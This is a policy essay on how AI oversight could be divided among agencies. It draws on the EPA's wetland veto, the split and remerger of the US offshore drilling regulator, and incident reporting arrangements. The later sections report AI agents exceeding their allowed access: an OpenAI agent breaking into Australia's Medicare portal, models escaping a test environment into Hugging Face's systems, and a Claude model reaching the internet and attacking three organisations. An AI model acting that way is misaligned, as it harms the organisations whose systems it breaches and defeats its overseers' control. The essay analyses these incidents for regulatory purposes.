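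Coordinating standards would be harder for AI models than for cars. The EPA and NHTSA measured almost the same thing, and a fixed number converts one measure into the other. Nothing comparable converts a model's score on a general test into a rate of dosing errors in a hospital. That rate also depends on the tool's instructions and on whether a pharmacist checks the answer. The agencies would have to do research before they could tell whether their standards agreed.

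The car rule took more than ten months from Obama's announcement, even with the target already chosen. A joint rule could set test methods and require retesting after an update, but decisions about particular models would therefore need a faster procedure. Each agency's technical staff should have to publish their own assessment of the final text. An agency could still sign a rule its experts had not examined, but the missing assessment would make that public.

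### Permits that a second agency can block

A company that wants to fill a wetland or dump rock into a stream usually needs a permit under section 404 of the Clean Water Act. The US Army Corps of Engineers issues these permits, using environmental guidelines that the EPA writes in consultation with the Corps. Section 404(c) lets the EPA block the use of a site if the harm to drinking water, fisheries, wildlife or recreation would be unacceptable. *Vetoing Wetland Permits Under Section 404(c) of the Clean Water Act*, a history by Blumm and Mering, calls this power of one federal agency over another's decisions "quite unusual".

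The EPA can object without using its veto. Under a 1992 agreement between the agencies, a dispute over a permit moves upwards in stages:

1. During the public comment period, the EPA's regional office warns the Corps that a project may do unacceptable harm to waters of national importance.
2. Within 25 days after the period ends, the head of the regional office confirms the objection.
3. If the Corps' local office still wants to issue the permit, it sends the EPA a draft. The region has 15 days to refer the case to EPA headquarters.
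4. Headquarters has 20 days to ask the Army's civilian leaders for a review.
5. The Army has 30 days to let the local office proceed, give it instructions or decide the application itself.

The local office holds the permit back in the meantime. If the Army rejects the objection, the EPA can still start a veto.

EPA's *Chronology of CWA Section 404(q) Actions* lists 20 disputes under this agreement from 1992 to 2019. Eleven reached the Army, which answered ten, nine of them within 33 days. The EPA withdrew the eleventh and five others that had not reached the Army. The remaining four appear to have stopped at EPA headquarters. So the agencies mostly met the deadlines, and an objection delayed an applicant by weeks instead of years. But the agencies rarely use the procedure now. Since January 2001, only one dispute has reached the Army, a 2009 case over a phosphate mine in North Carolina.

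A veto takes longer. The regional office publishes a proposal, takes public comments for 30 to 60 days and usually holds a hearing. It then sends a recommendation to headquarters. Headquarters gives the applicant and the Corps 15 days to fix the problem and is supposed to decide within 60 days of receiving the recommendation. Based on the dates in EPA's fact sheet *Veto Authority*, the 14 vetoes took between 6 and 20 months, with a median of about 10.5 months.

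### How much influence the veto gives

The EPA has used its veto 14 times since 1972, while the Corps authorises roughly 74,000 activities each year. At that rate, the EPA has blocked about one in every 260,000. The ratio exaggerates the EPA's restraint, since most of those activities are small jobs that the Corps approves in bulk under general permits. But the EPA rarely vetoes even large projects, and 11 of the 14 vetoes date from 1990 or earlier.

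Vetoes could be rare because the threat of one works. An applicant who expects a veto has reason to shrink the project or move it, and the Corps has reason to refuse permits that the EPA would block anyway. Vetoes could also be rare because the EPA has grown reluctant to oppose the Army and a developer at once. The public lists don't show which explanation is right. For example, they record that the EPA withdrew an objection to an Alaskan oil project in May 2019, a month after raising it, but not what it got in return.

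The uncommon cases show the problem more clearly. Pebble is a proposed copper and gold mine near the headwaters of Bristol Bay in Alaska, home of the world's largest sockeye salmon fishery. Sheldon (2026), in *Federal judge hears oral arguments in Pebble mine case, decision pending*, describes a 16-year process. The EPA's dates cover only about a year because they start when the agency reopened its review in 2022. The EPA proposed restrictions under Obama, dropped them under Trump and issued the veto under Biden in January 2023, more than two years after the Corps had already refused the permit.

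After Trump returned to office, his administration surprised many people by defending the veto (Willson, 2026, *Trump defends Biden's Alaska mine veto in court*). On December 1, 2026, a federal judge largely upheld the veto, accepting three of the EPA's four findings of unacceptable harm (Alaska Beacon, 2026, *Federal judge upholds EPA's extraordinary ban of Pebble Mine in Alaska*). She ruled against the part of the veto covering possible alternative designs and asked for more argument on it.

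The Pebble veto thus survived a change of president better than the car rule did. An EPA veto stays in force until someone undoes it, whereas two agencies have to choose to cooperate again on each new rule. Later officials can still read a veto narrowly. In 2008 the EPA vetoed the Yazoo Pumps, a flood control project in Mississippi. EPA's *Chronology of CWA Section 404(c) Actions* lists later letters on whether the veto covered revised versions. In 2020 the agency decided that the veto did not cover that year's plan, in 2021 it reversed that decision, and in January 2025 it cleared another plan.

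Industry objects most to vetoes issued after a permit has been granted. In 2011 the EPA withdrew much of a permit that the Corps had issued four years earlier for the Spruce No. 1 coal mine in West Virginia, and a federal appeals court later ruled that it had the power to do so. The Fix the EPA Veto Coalition (2026), an industry alliance, wrote to Trump that a future administration could use this power against projects already under construction. CEI (2025), a free-market campaign group, wants the EPA to renounce vetoes both after a permit and before an application, and complains that Alaska had little say over Pebble. Both groups have an interest in the outcome, but the worry that companies could lose their investment is reasonable. But a veto that expires when the Corps signs a permit could not be used against harm that nobody foresaw at the time.

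### A veto over one use of a model

If AI oversight followed this design, a central authority could clear a frontier model for release while the FDA kept the power to bar it from particular medical uses. The EPA's veto applies to a defined site and leaves the company free to build elsewhere. Similarly, the FDA could stop hospitals from using a model to calculate doses while still letting schoolchildren use it.

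A veto would delay fewer releases than requiring every sectoral regulator to consent, because the FDA could do nothing if it had no concerns. But others couldn't tell whether the FDA was satisfied or too overworked to object, so it would need early access to the central authority's findings and enough staff to read them.

The veto power would also have to continue after release, because the hypothetical Monday update changed a model that hospitals were already using. To reduce uncertainty for businesses, Congress could allow a late veto only when the model had changed or new evidence had appeared. The EPA's pace would be far too slow if a model were recommending wrong doses. Even in an emergency, the EPA can only ask the Corps to suspend a permit while the EPA considers a veto. A medical regulator would need the authority to suspend the dangerous use on its own for a few weeks, and would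 then have to justify a longer ban.

Such a veto would not help the bank's customers unless the loss of the hospital market persuaded the developer to repair the model.

### An agency that sold leases and inspected rigs

The Minerals Management Service, which the Interior Department created in 1982, leased areas of seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the money and inspected the rigs. Offshore energy brought in around $6.5 billion in 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of the Interior (DOI) Reorganization of Ocean Energy Programs*. An inspector who stopped a well to check its safety equipment also delayed production, which the rest of the agency was supposed to encourage.

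On April 20, 2010, the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and causing the largest marine oil spill in US history. That September, an Interior Department board found that the emphasis on developing oil and gas might have come at the expense of protecting the environment. By then the department had begun to break up the agency that oversaw offshore drilling, the Minerals Management Service. It moved revenue collection to a separate office and, in October 2011, split the rest into two bureaus, one for leasing and planning and the other for safety and environmental enforcement.

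The Interior Department ordered the split of its offshore agency in May 2010, eight months before an independent commission issued its report, although NRDC's *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster* credits the split to that commission's recommendation. The commission wanted a stronger arrangement, with a safety agency inside the department whose head would serve a fixed term. The head of the new safety bureau had no fixed term, and the bureau answered to the same assistant secretary as the leasing bureau.

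Reviewers found that the new bureau had inherited many of the old problems. Government Executive's *Interior's reorganization after Gulf oil spill falls short* (2012) summarises an early GAO audit that found missing data and difficulty in judging which operations were risky. GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2016) was harsher:

- The bureau still investigated accidents under policies that predated the spill.
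- It had no written criteria for choosing between a warning, a fine and other penalties, so companies could not predict what a violation would cost them.
- It had hired a consultant to assess its oversight and design enforcement tools, then adopted none of the tools.
- In 2015 it put environmental compliance staff back under regional managers, although it had moved them out in 2011 to stop other priorities from crowding out their work. GAO could find no clear reason for the change.

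GAO examined procedures and did not count accidents avoided, and large blowouts are so rare that a few years without one prove little. Its findings do show that separating safety from leasing gave the inspectors a clearer purpose but not better methods.

### The merger of July 2026

On July 10, 2026, the Interior Secretary reunited the two bureaus as the Marine Minerals Administration. The order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, criticises the duplication of managers and computer systems and the need for staff to coordinate across two organisations with overlapping work. It keeps the existing safety rules and leaves revenue collection separate. It also attributes the disaster mainly to failures by the companies, not to how the old agency was organised.

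That argument is weaker than it looks, because the regulator existed to catch such failures. The complaint about duplication is more convincing, because decisions about where a company may drill and how it must drill safely require some of the same engineers and geologists. GAO's criticisms also give little reason to think that the separate safety bureau was working well.

But the department also justified the merger by saying it would speed up permits, according to AP's *Trump administration to rejoin offshore drilling agencies*. Northey and Stevenson (2026) report in *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge* that both bureaus had lost scores of staff and that the administration planned further funding cuts. When one manager has too few people for both leasing and inspection, inspection is easier to neglect, because nobody can see which accidents a skipped inspection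 would have prevented. Stevenson (2026) writes in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* that former investigators have warned of trouble for safety oversight, and senior Democrats have asked GAO to examine the merger. The new director has nine months to set out who will be in charge of safety enforcement, so it is too early to judge the result.

### Promoting AI and policing it

The FRONTIER Act would put oversight of frontier models in the US Commerce Department, which also helps American companies sell technology abroad. That mission would create pressure on the department, even though it does not collect royalties from the companies it would police, as the old offshore agency did. A Secretary who had spent the year promoting a developer's products to foreign governments would be reluctant to announce that one of that developer's models was too dangerous to use.

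The bill would make a separate Under Secretary responsible for safety, which resembles the offshore arrangement after 2011. But the Under Secretary would answer to the same Secretary as the officials in charge of promoting the industry. The Secretary could dismiss the Under Secretary and would personally hold the emergency power to suspend a model. A fixed term for the Under Secretary would help, as would a requirement to publish the Under Secretary's advice whenever the Secretary rejected it.

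Moving oversight to sectoral regulators would not remove the conflict entirely. Britain's financial regulators, for example, have had a secondary duty since 2023 to support growth and competitiveness. A bank supervisor may also want banks to adopt AI because it expects better fraud detection. But sectoral regulators have less reason to protect a particular developer, since a bank can usually buy its model from a different developer. If a central authority and a medical regulator judged the same model, and the medical regulator had seen the test results, it could say openly that the central authority had been too lenient.

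Complete separation also has a drawback, because officials who buy models for the government or help companies build data centres learn things that inspectors need to know, such as which developer is about to release a new system. Inspectors should be able to demand that information, but those officials should have no say over what the inspectors conclude.

A separation is also harder to undo when Congress creates it. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1974, when Congress abolished it by statute and gave safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, so no cabinet secretary can merge the two functions again. The Interior Department divided its offshore agency by a secretary's order, and 16 years later another secretary's order recombined leasing and safety.

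## Who learns of a problem with a model, and who can act on it?

An AI regulator could be as poorly equipped as the offshore safety bureau was, because most of the evidence about a frontier model is on its developer's computers and few officials know how to interpret it. In late 2026, the public bodies best at examining models mostly had no power to correct them, while many agencies with strong legal powers knew little about them.

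### Budgets, staff and powers

CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, gets $10 million a year. That is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to an Associated Press story that ABC News carried in November 2026. If a good AI engineer costs $1 million a year, as Thomas estimates, that budget would pay for ten. Government salaries are much lower, so the centre can employ more people than that, but it has to persuade them to give up most of what a developer would pay. In April the administration hired a director for the centre and fired them within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

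The table compares the centre with other bodies. The figures for the EU and the two sectoral regulators are approximate and date from 2025.

| Body | Resources | What it can make the developer of a general-purpose model do |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (US) | $10 million a year | Nothing; developers cooperate voluntarily |
| AI Security Institute (Britain) | About $80 million a year | Nothing; developers cooperate voluntarily |
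| AI Office (EU) | More than 125 staff | Hand over documents, allow tests, correct or withdraw a model |
| FDA (US) | $7 billion a year for all its work | Probably nothing, unless the developer offers the model for medical use |
| FCA (Britain) | 5,000 staff and £780 million a year for all its work | Little, unless the developer carries on a regulated financial activity |

These totals are hard to compare. The AI Office also funds research and promotes the use of AI, so only some of its staff examine models. Most people at the FDA and the FCA do work unrelated to AI, and it is unclear from either total how many could test a language model. Ofcom reported having about 60 AI experts in 2024, but smaller regulators may have only a few.

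More money alone would not fix the American centre's weakness, because the British institute has eight times as much and still depends on developers to give it access to their models. *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in British oversight. These include having no legal right of access to models, no mandatory incident reports and no power to stop a dangerous model.

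The United States has a similar problem. In September Trump asked leading AI companies to police themselves under a voluntary safety pact, but his administration has not said how it will check whether they comply. CAISSI would be the obvious body to do this, but it would need more staff and a right to see the companies' records.

### Why agencies withhold what they know

An agency without its own experts could rely on another agency's findings if it were legally allowed to see them. Three kinds of secrecy limit this access.

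Trade secrets are the most common legal barrier to sharing information. An American official who reveals a company's trade secrets without legal authority can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year. A stricter rule generally bars the FDA from sharing trade secrets it obtained through its main regulatory powers with anyone outside the health department, except courts and Congress. If the maker of the hypothetical dosing tool told the FDA how its product prepares patient records for the model, the FDA might need the maker's consent to tell CAISI. But the fact that a tool gave a patient the wrong dose is not a trade secret, and the FDA already publishes many reports of injuries from medical devices. The legal barrier is therefore narrower than a cautious official may assume. Officials have little reason to test its limits, because they could be prosecuted for sharing too much and are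 seldom penalized for withholding information.

Some regulators also work under confidentiality laws that cover far more than trade secrets. In Britain it is a crime for the FCA to disclose confidential information it receives in its work unless the company consents or the law provides a "gateway", which is permission to tell a listed body for a listed purpose. A new regulator of AI models would have no gateway of its own until the government created one. Drafters could easily include one in the statute that sets up the regulator, but they could also easily overlook it.

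Classified results, such as those of the hacking tests under Trump's June order, are harder to share. Intelligence agencies often write a short unclassified summary that tells officials without security clearances what to do, without revealing how the agency got its information. A summary might tell the FDA that hospitals should not connect a certain version of a model to their networks before a given date. But the FDA would have to take that on trust, and could not judge whether the risk outweighed the harm of switching off a useful tool.

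Companies can consent to agencies sharing information about their models, and a legislature could make that consent a condition of supplying a frontier model. Developers would reasonably want limits in return, because each additional agency that holds a model's test results is another place they could be stolen from.

### What a standing supervisor can learn

An agency that has to request documents must first know which ones to ask for. This is less of a problem for a supervisor who works with a company continuously. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, published by the research group GovAI, describes supervision as giving officials both powers to gather information and wide discretion over how to use those powers. Bank examiners are a familiar example of this kind of supervisor.

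The article recommends supervision only where no other form of regulation can achieve the aim, the aim matters more than the risks of giving officials so much discretion, and supervision could work. It concludes that frontier AI developers meet this test. The last condition is probably the weakest part of the case, because a government that cannot recruit enough people to test models may not be able to recruit enough to supervise the companies that make them.

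A supervisor with access to a developer's staff and records could learn things that rarely appear in a safety report. They could read the internal incident log, including incidents the company decided not to report. They could ask the engineers who monitor test runs how many alerts they get and how many they read. If a safety team had objected to a release, the supervisor could find out whether the objection reached the people who made the decision. The supervisor could do all this without first finding that the company had broken a rule, whereas an ordinary investigation often can't start without such a finding.

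A single supervisor could also collect information for several agencies. If the FDA wanted to know whether a developer had tested a model on long patient records, it could send the question to the supervisor, who would know which engineer to ask. The developer would then deal with one set of officials instead of ten. The arrangement would fail if the supervisor focused only on catastrophic risks and put the FDA's questions last, so the FDA would need a right to an answer by a fixed date.

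Access does not guarantee action, as the Washington Mutual case showed. Nor can a supervisor read records that the company has not made.

### The Medicare breach

Both limits bear on a 2026 data breach in Australia. An OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, was researching medical spending when it broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs who knew what from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government presented to parliament on November 23.

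The agent got into the portal early on June 19 and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, after reviewing billions of past test and training runs. On September 10 OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the email in a daily check almost 36 hours after it arrived, and confirmed the weakness on September 15. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email.

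About 92 days thus passed between the break-in and the moment when the main responsible officials knew of it.

| Period | Length | Cause of the delay | What might shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 19 to August 12 | At most 54 days | OpenAI had not found the breach | Better monitoring of test runs |
| August 12 to September 10 | At least 29 days | OpenAI had not told Australia | A legal deadline for reporting |
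| September 10 to about September 19 | 9 days | The news stayed inside Services Australia | A staffed reporting point and a duty to pass reports on |

A 72-hour reporting deadline would have saved nearly four weeks, but it would not have shortened the longest delay, because such deadlines usually start when the company discovers the incident. A supervisor at OpenAI could have seen the August record and called Canberra. In June, the supervisor could only have asked why nobody was watching what the agent did, though that might have been more useful.

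The incident fell within the responsibilities of several Australian bodies. Services Australia was responsible for the portal, and the Australian Signals Directorate and the National Cyber Security Coordinator were responsible for the response to cyber attacks. The AI Safety Institute was responsible for expertise on the model, and the federal police for any crime. The privacy regulator would also have been responsible if the agent had taken personal data, but OpenAI reported no evidence that it had, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the direct effects as minor. None of these bodies knew about the incident before September 10, so there is no sign that they fought over it or duplicated each other's work before then.

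The main problem was therefore missing information, but the law also gave no Australian agency clear power to make OpenAI change how it ran its agents. Albanese did not answer directly when a reporter asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had technically broken no law, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

The government ordered a rapid review, run by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) with the agencies involved. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* covered reporting thresholds and pathways, the roles of government bodies, AI companies' duties to cooperate, and whether existing penalties were adequate. On November 10 the government accepted all 18 recommendations but withheld the full report, apparently for national security reasons. The defence minister, Richard Marles, said the report showed that the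 country had really good cyber protections, a claim outsiders cannot check. An earlier public audit found in 2024 that Services Australia's arrangements for managing cyber incidents were only "partly effective", according to GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024).

Australia plans a dedicated AI safety regulator, with legislation due in 2027. The regulator could penalise companies that do not notify the government rapidly or do not allow independent checks of their models. The AI Safety Institute, part of the industry department, would carry out the checks. This arrangement separates testing from punishment and lets the institute keep its specialists together, but the regulator would depend on the institute's staff for much of its evidence. The Australian Computer Society asked where the qualified people were in the plan. The question is fair,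 though the society represents technology workers and so has an interest in the answer.

### The European Commission's inquiry

European officials learned of the Hugging Face breach much sooner. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. It also notified the EU authorities. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

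The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected organisations based in the EU.

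As of December 6, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission might do so in December or January, while a spokesperson said it was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

It is uncertain whether proceedings would succeed. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape from tests. The developers argue that the Act's exclusion for research and testing before release clearly applies to an agent that escapes during an internal test.

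The Commission could reply that the duty to assess systemic risks covers those that stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. It could also argue, as Bloomberg's sources suggested, that the incidents count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That argument is most persuasive if the escaped model was a version of one already on the market. If it was entirely new, the developer can answer that the duty had not yet begun.

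The Commission would probably do better to rely on the duty to assess risks than on the exception for tests in real-world conditions. The exclusion does not cover those tests, and an agent that attacks a real company is plainly no longer in a laboratory. But the Act defines the tests as trials of a system for its intended purpose, and an accidental escape fits that definition poorly.

The AI Office has a stronger legal basis for asking questions than it would have for ordering a change, because it can fine a company for incomplete or misleading answers to a valid request. But a developer could argue that a request about excluded research is invalid.

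European police forces could investigate the break-ins, national cybersecurity agencies could help any victims in their countries, and data protection authorities could act if personal data had leaked. None of them could require a developer to contain its models better before the next test. If the AI Act's research exclusion applies, the whole Act does not cover the case, so the national AI authorities could not take over from the AI Office. The AI Office lacked some details, but its main difficulty is that it may not have the legal authority to act. The FTC, which is investigating the same two companies, does not face a research exclusion.

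### One reporting point or many

Both cases became public largely because companies chose to disclose them. Fischer and Presta (2026) note in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies now decide how, when and what to report after an AI system breaks out. Companies have this discretion partly because of the thresholds in existing laws. California requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, but its officials said the Hugging Face breach did not qualify, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

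The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed public information on 24 countries up to the end of August 2026. Fewer than 30 percent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, although most had relatively well-prepared institutions. The study comes from an organisation based in China, and its leaders include a researcher from the University of Cambridge. Because it relied on public information, it does not cover arrangements that governments keep secret.

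Governments that want more reports have to decide where companies should send them. Under parallel reporting, a company reports to each agency separately. Each agency gets the facts it needs for its own work, and if one overlooks a report, the others still learn of the incident. But the company has to duplicate work, and may spend the first day of an emergency filling in forms. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, administered by 22 agencies, with different definitions and deadlines.

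With a single reporting point, the company files once, and the officials who receive the reports can compare cases from different fields, which no sectoral regulator can do alone. But other agencies then depend on that office to alert them. The Services Australia inbox shows what can happen when a notice reaches only one place and nobody there has a duty to pass it on, although it was not a national reporting point.

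A combination seems better than either. Once the rules under a 2022 US law on attacks against critical infrastructure take effect, any federal agency that receives an incident report must pass it to the cybersecurity agency CISA within 24 hours. CISA would then get the report even if the company sent it to another agency. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single entry point for reports required by several EU laws on cybersecurity and data protection. The entry point would send each responsible authority a copy. AI incident reporting could work the same way, with one form, automatic copies to every agency that has a claim, and a named official who must confirm receipt.

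The form should record the name and version of the underlying model. Otherwise, nobody could connect the hospital's wrong doses with the bank's leaked account data after the hypothetical Monday update, even if both reports reached the same office.

Counting reports would not be enough either. Suppose 1,000 products use the same model and each has a 1 percent chance of producing a report in any week. The office would get about ten reports in an average week, but the number could range from four to 16 by chance. One extra report from a hospital and another from a bank would not stand out. Someone would have to read them and notice that both faults began after the same update and involved long records. A reporting point therefore needs analysts who understand models, or at least a fast way to ask CAISSI or the developer.

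Companies will also report more if they do not expect each report to become evidence against them. Australian law already limits how cybersecurity officials can use what a hacked company tells them. The rapid review recommended exploring similar protection for AI developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). It also recommended considering a new crime for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm. The two ideas could conflict. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its old records, and a company that feared prosecution might search less thoroughly. Parliament could reduce that risk by treating a thorough search and a prompt report as evidence that the company took reasonable steps.

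American aviation divides this work between two agencies. Since 1976, pilots have sent confidential reports of their mistakes to the space agency NASA, because they did not trust the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend their licences. NASA removes the names and shares the lessons. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents. For AI, a testing body such as CAISI could collect reports of near misses in this way, while serious incidents would go straight to the regulator.

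Serious incidents also need an investigator other than the company. GovAI points out that the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation, and that the voluntary inquiries after incidents such as the Hugging Face breach did not answer important questions. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes. It is separate from the aviation regulator, so it can criticise the regulator. The board cannot order changes, but the Secretary of Transportation must respond to its recommendations within 90 days. A similar board for AI would need a right to see developers' logs and enough specialists to read them. At market salaries, a team of ten would cost as much as CAISI does now.
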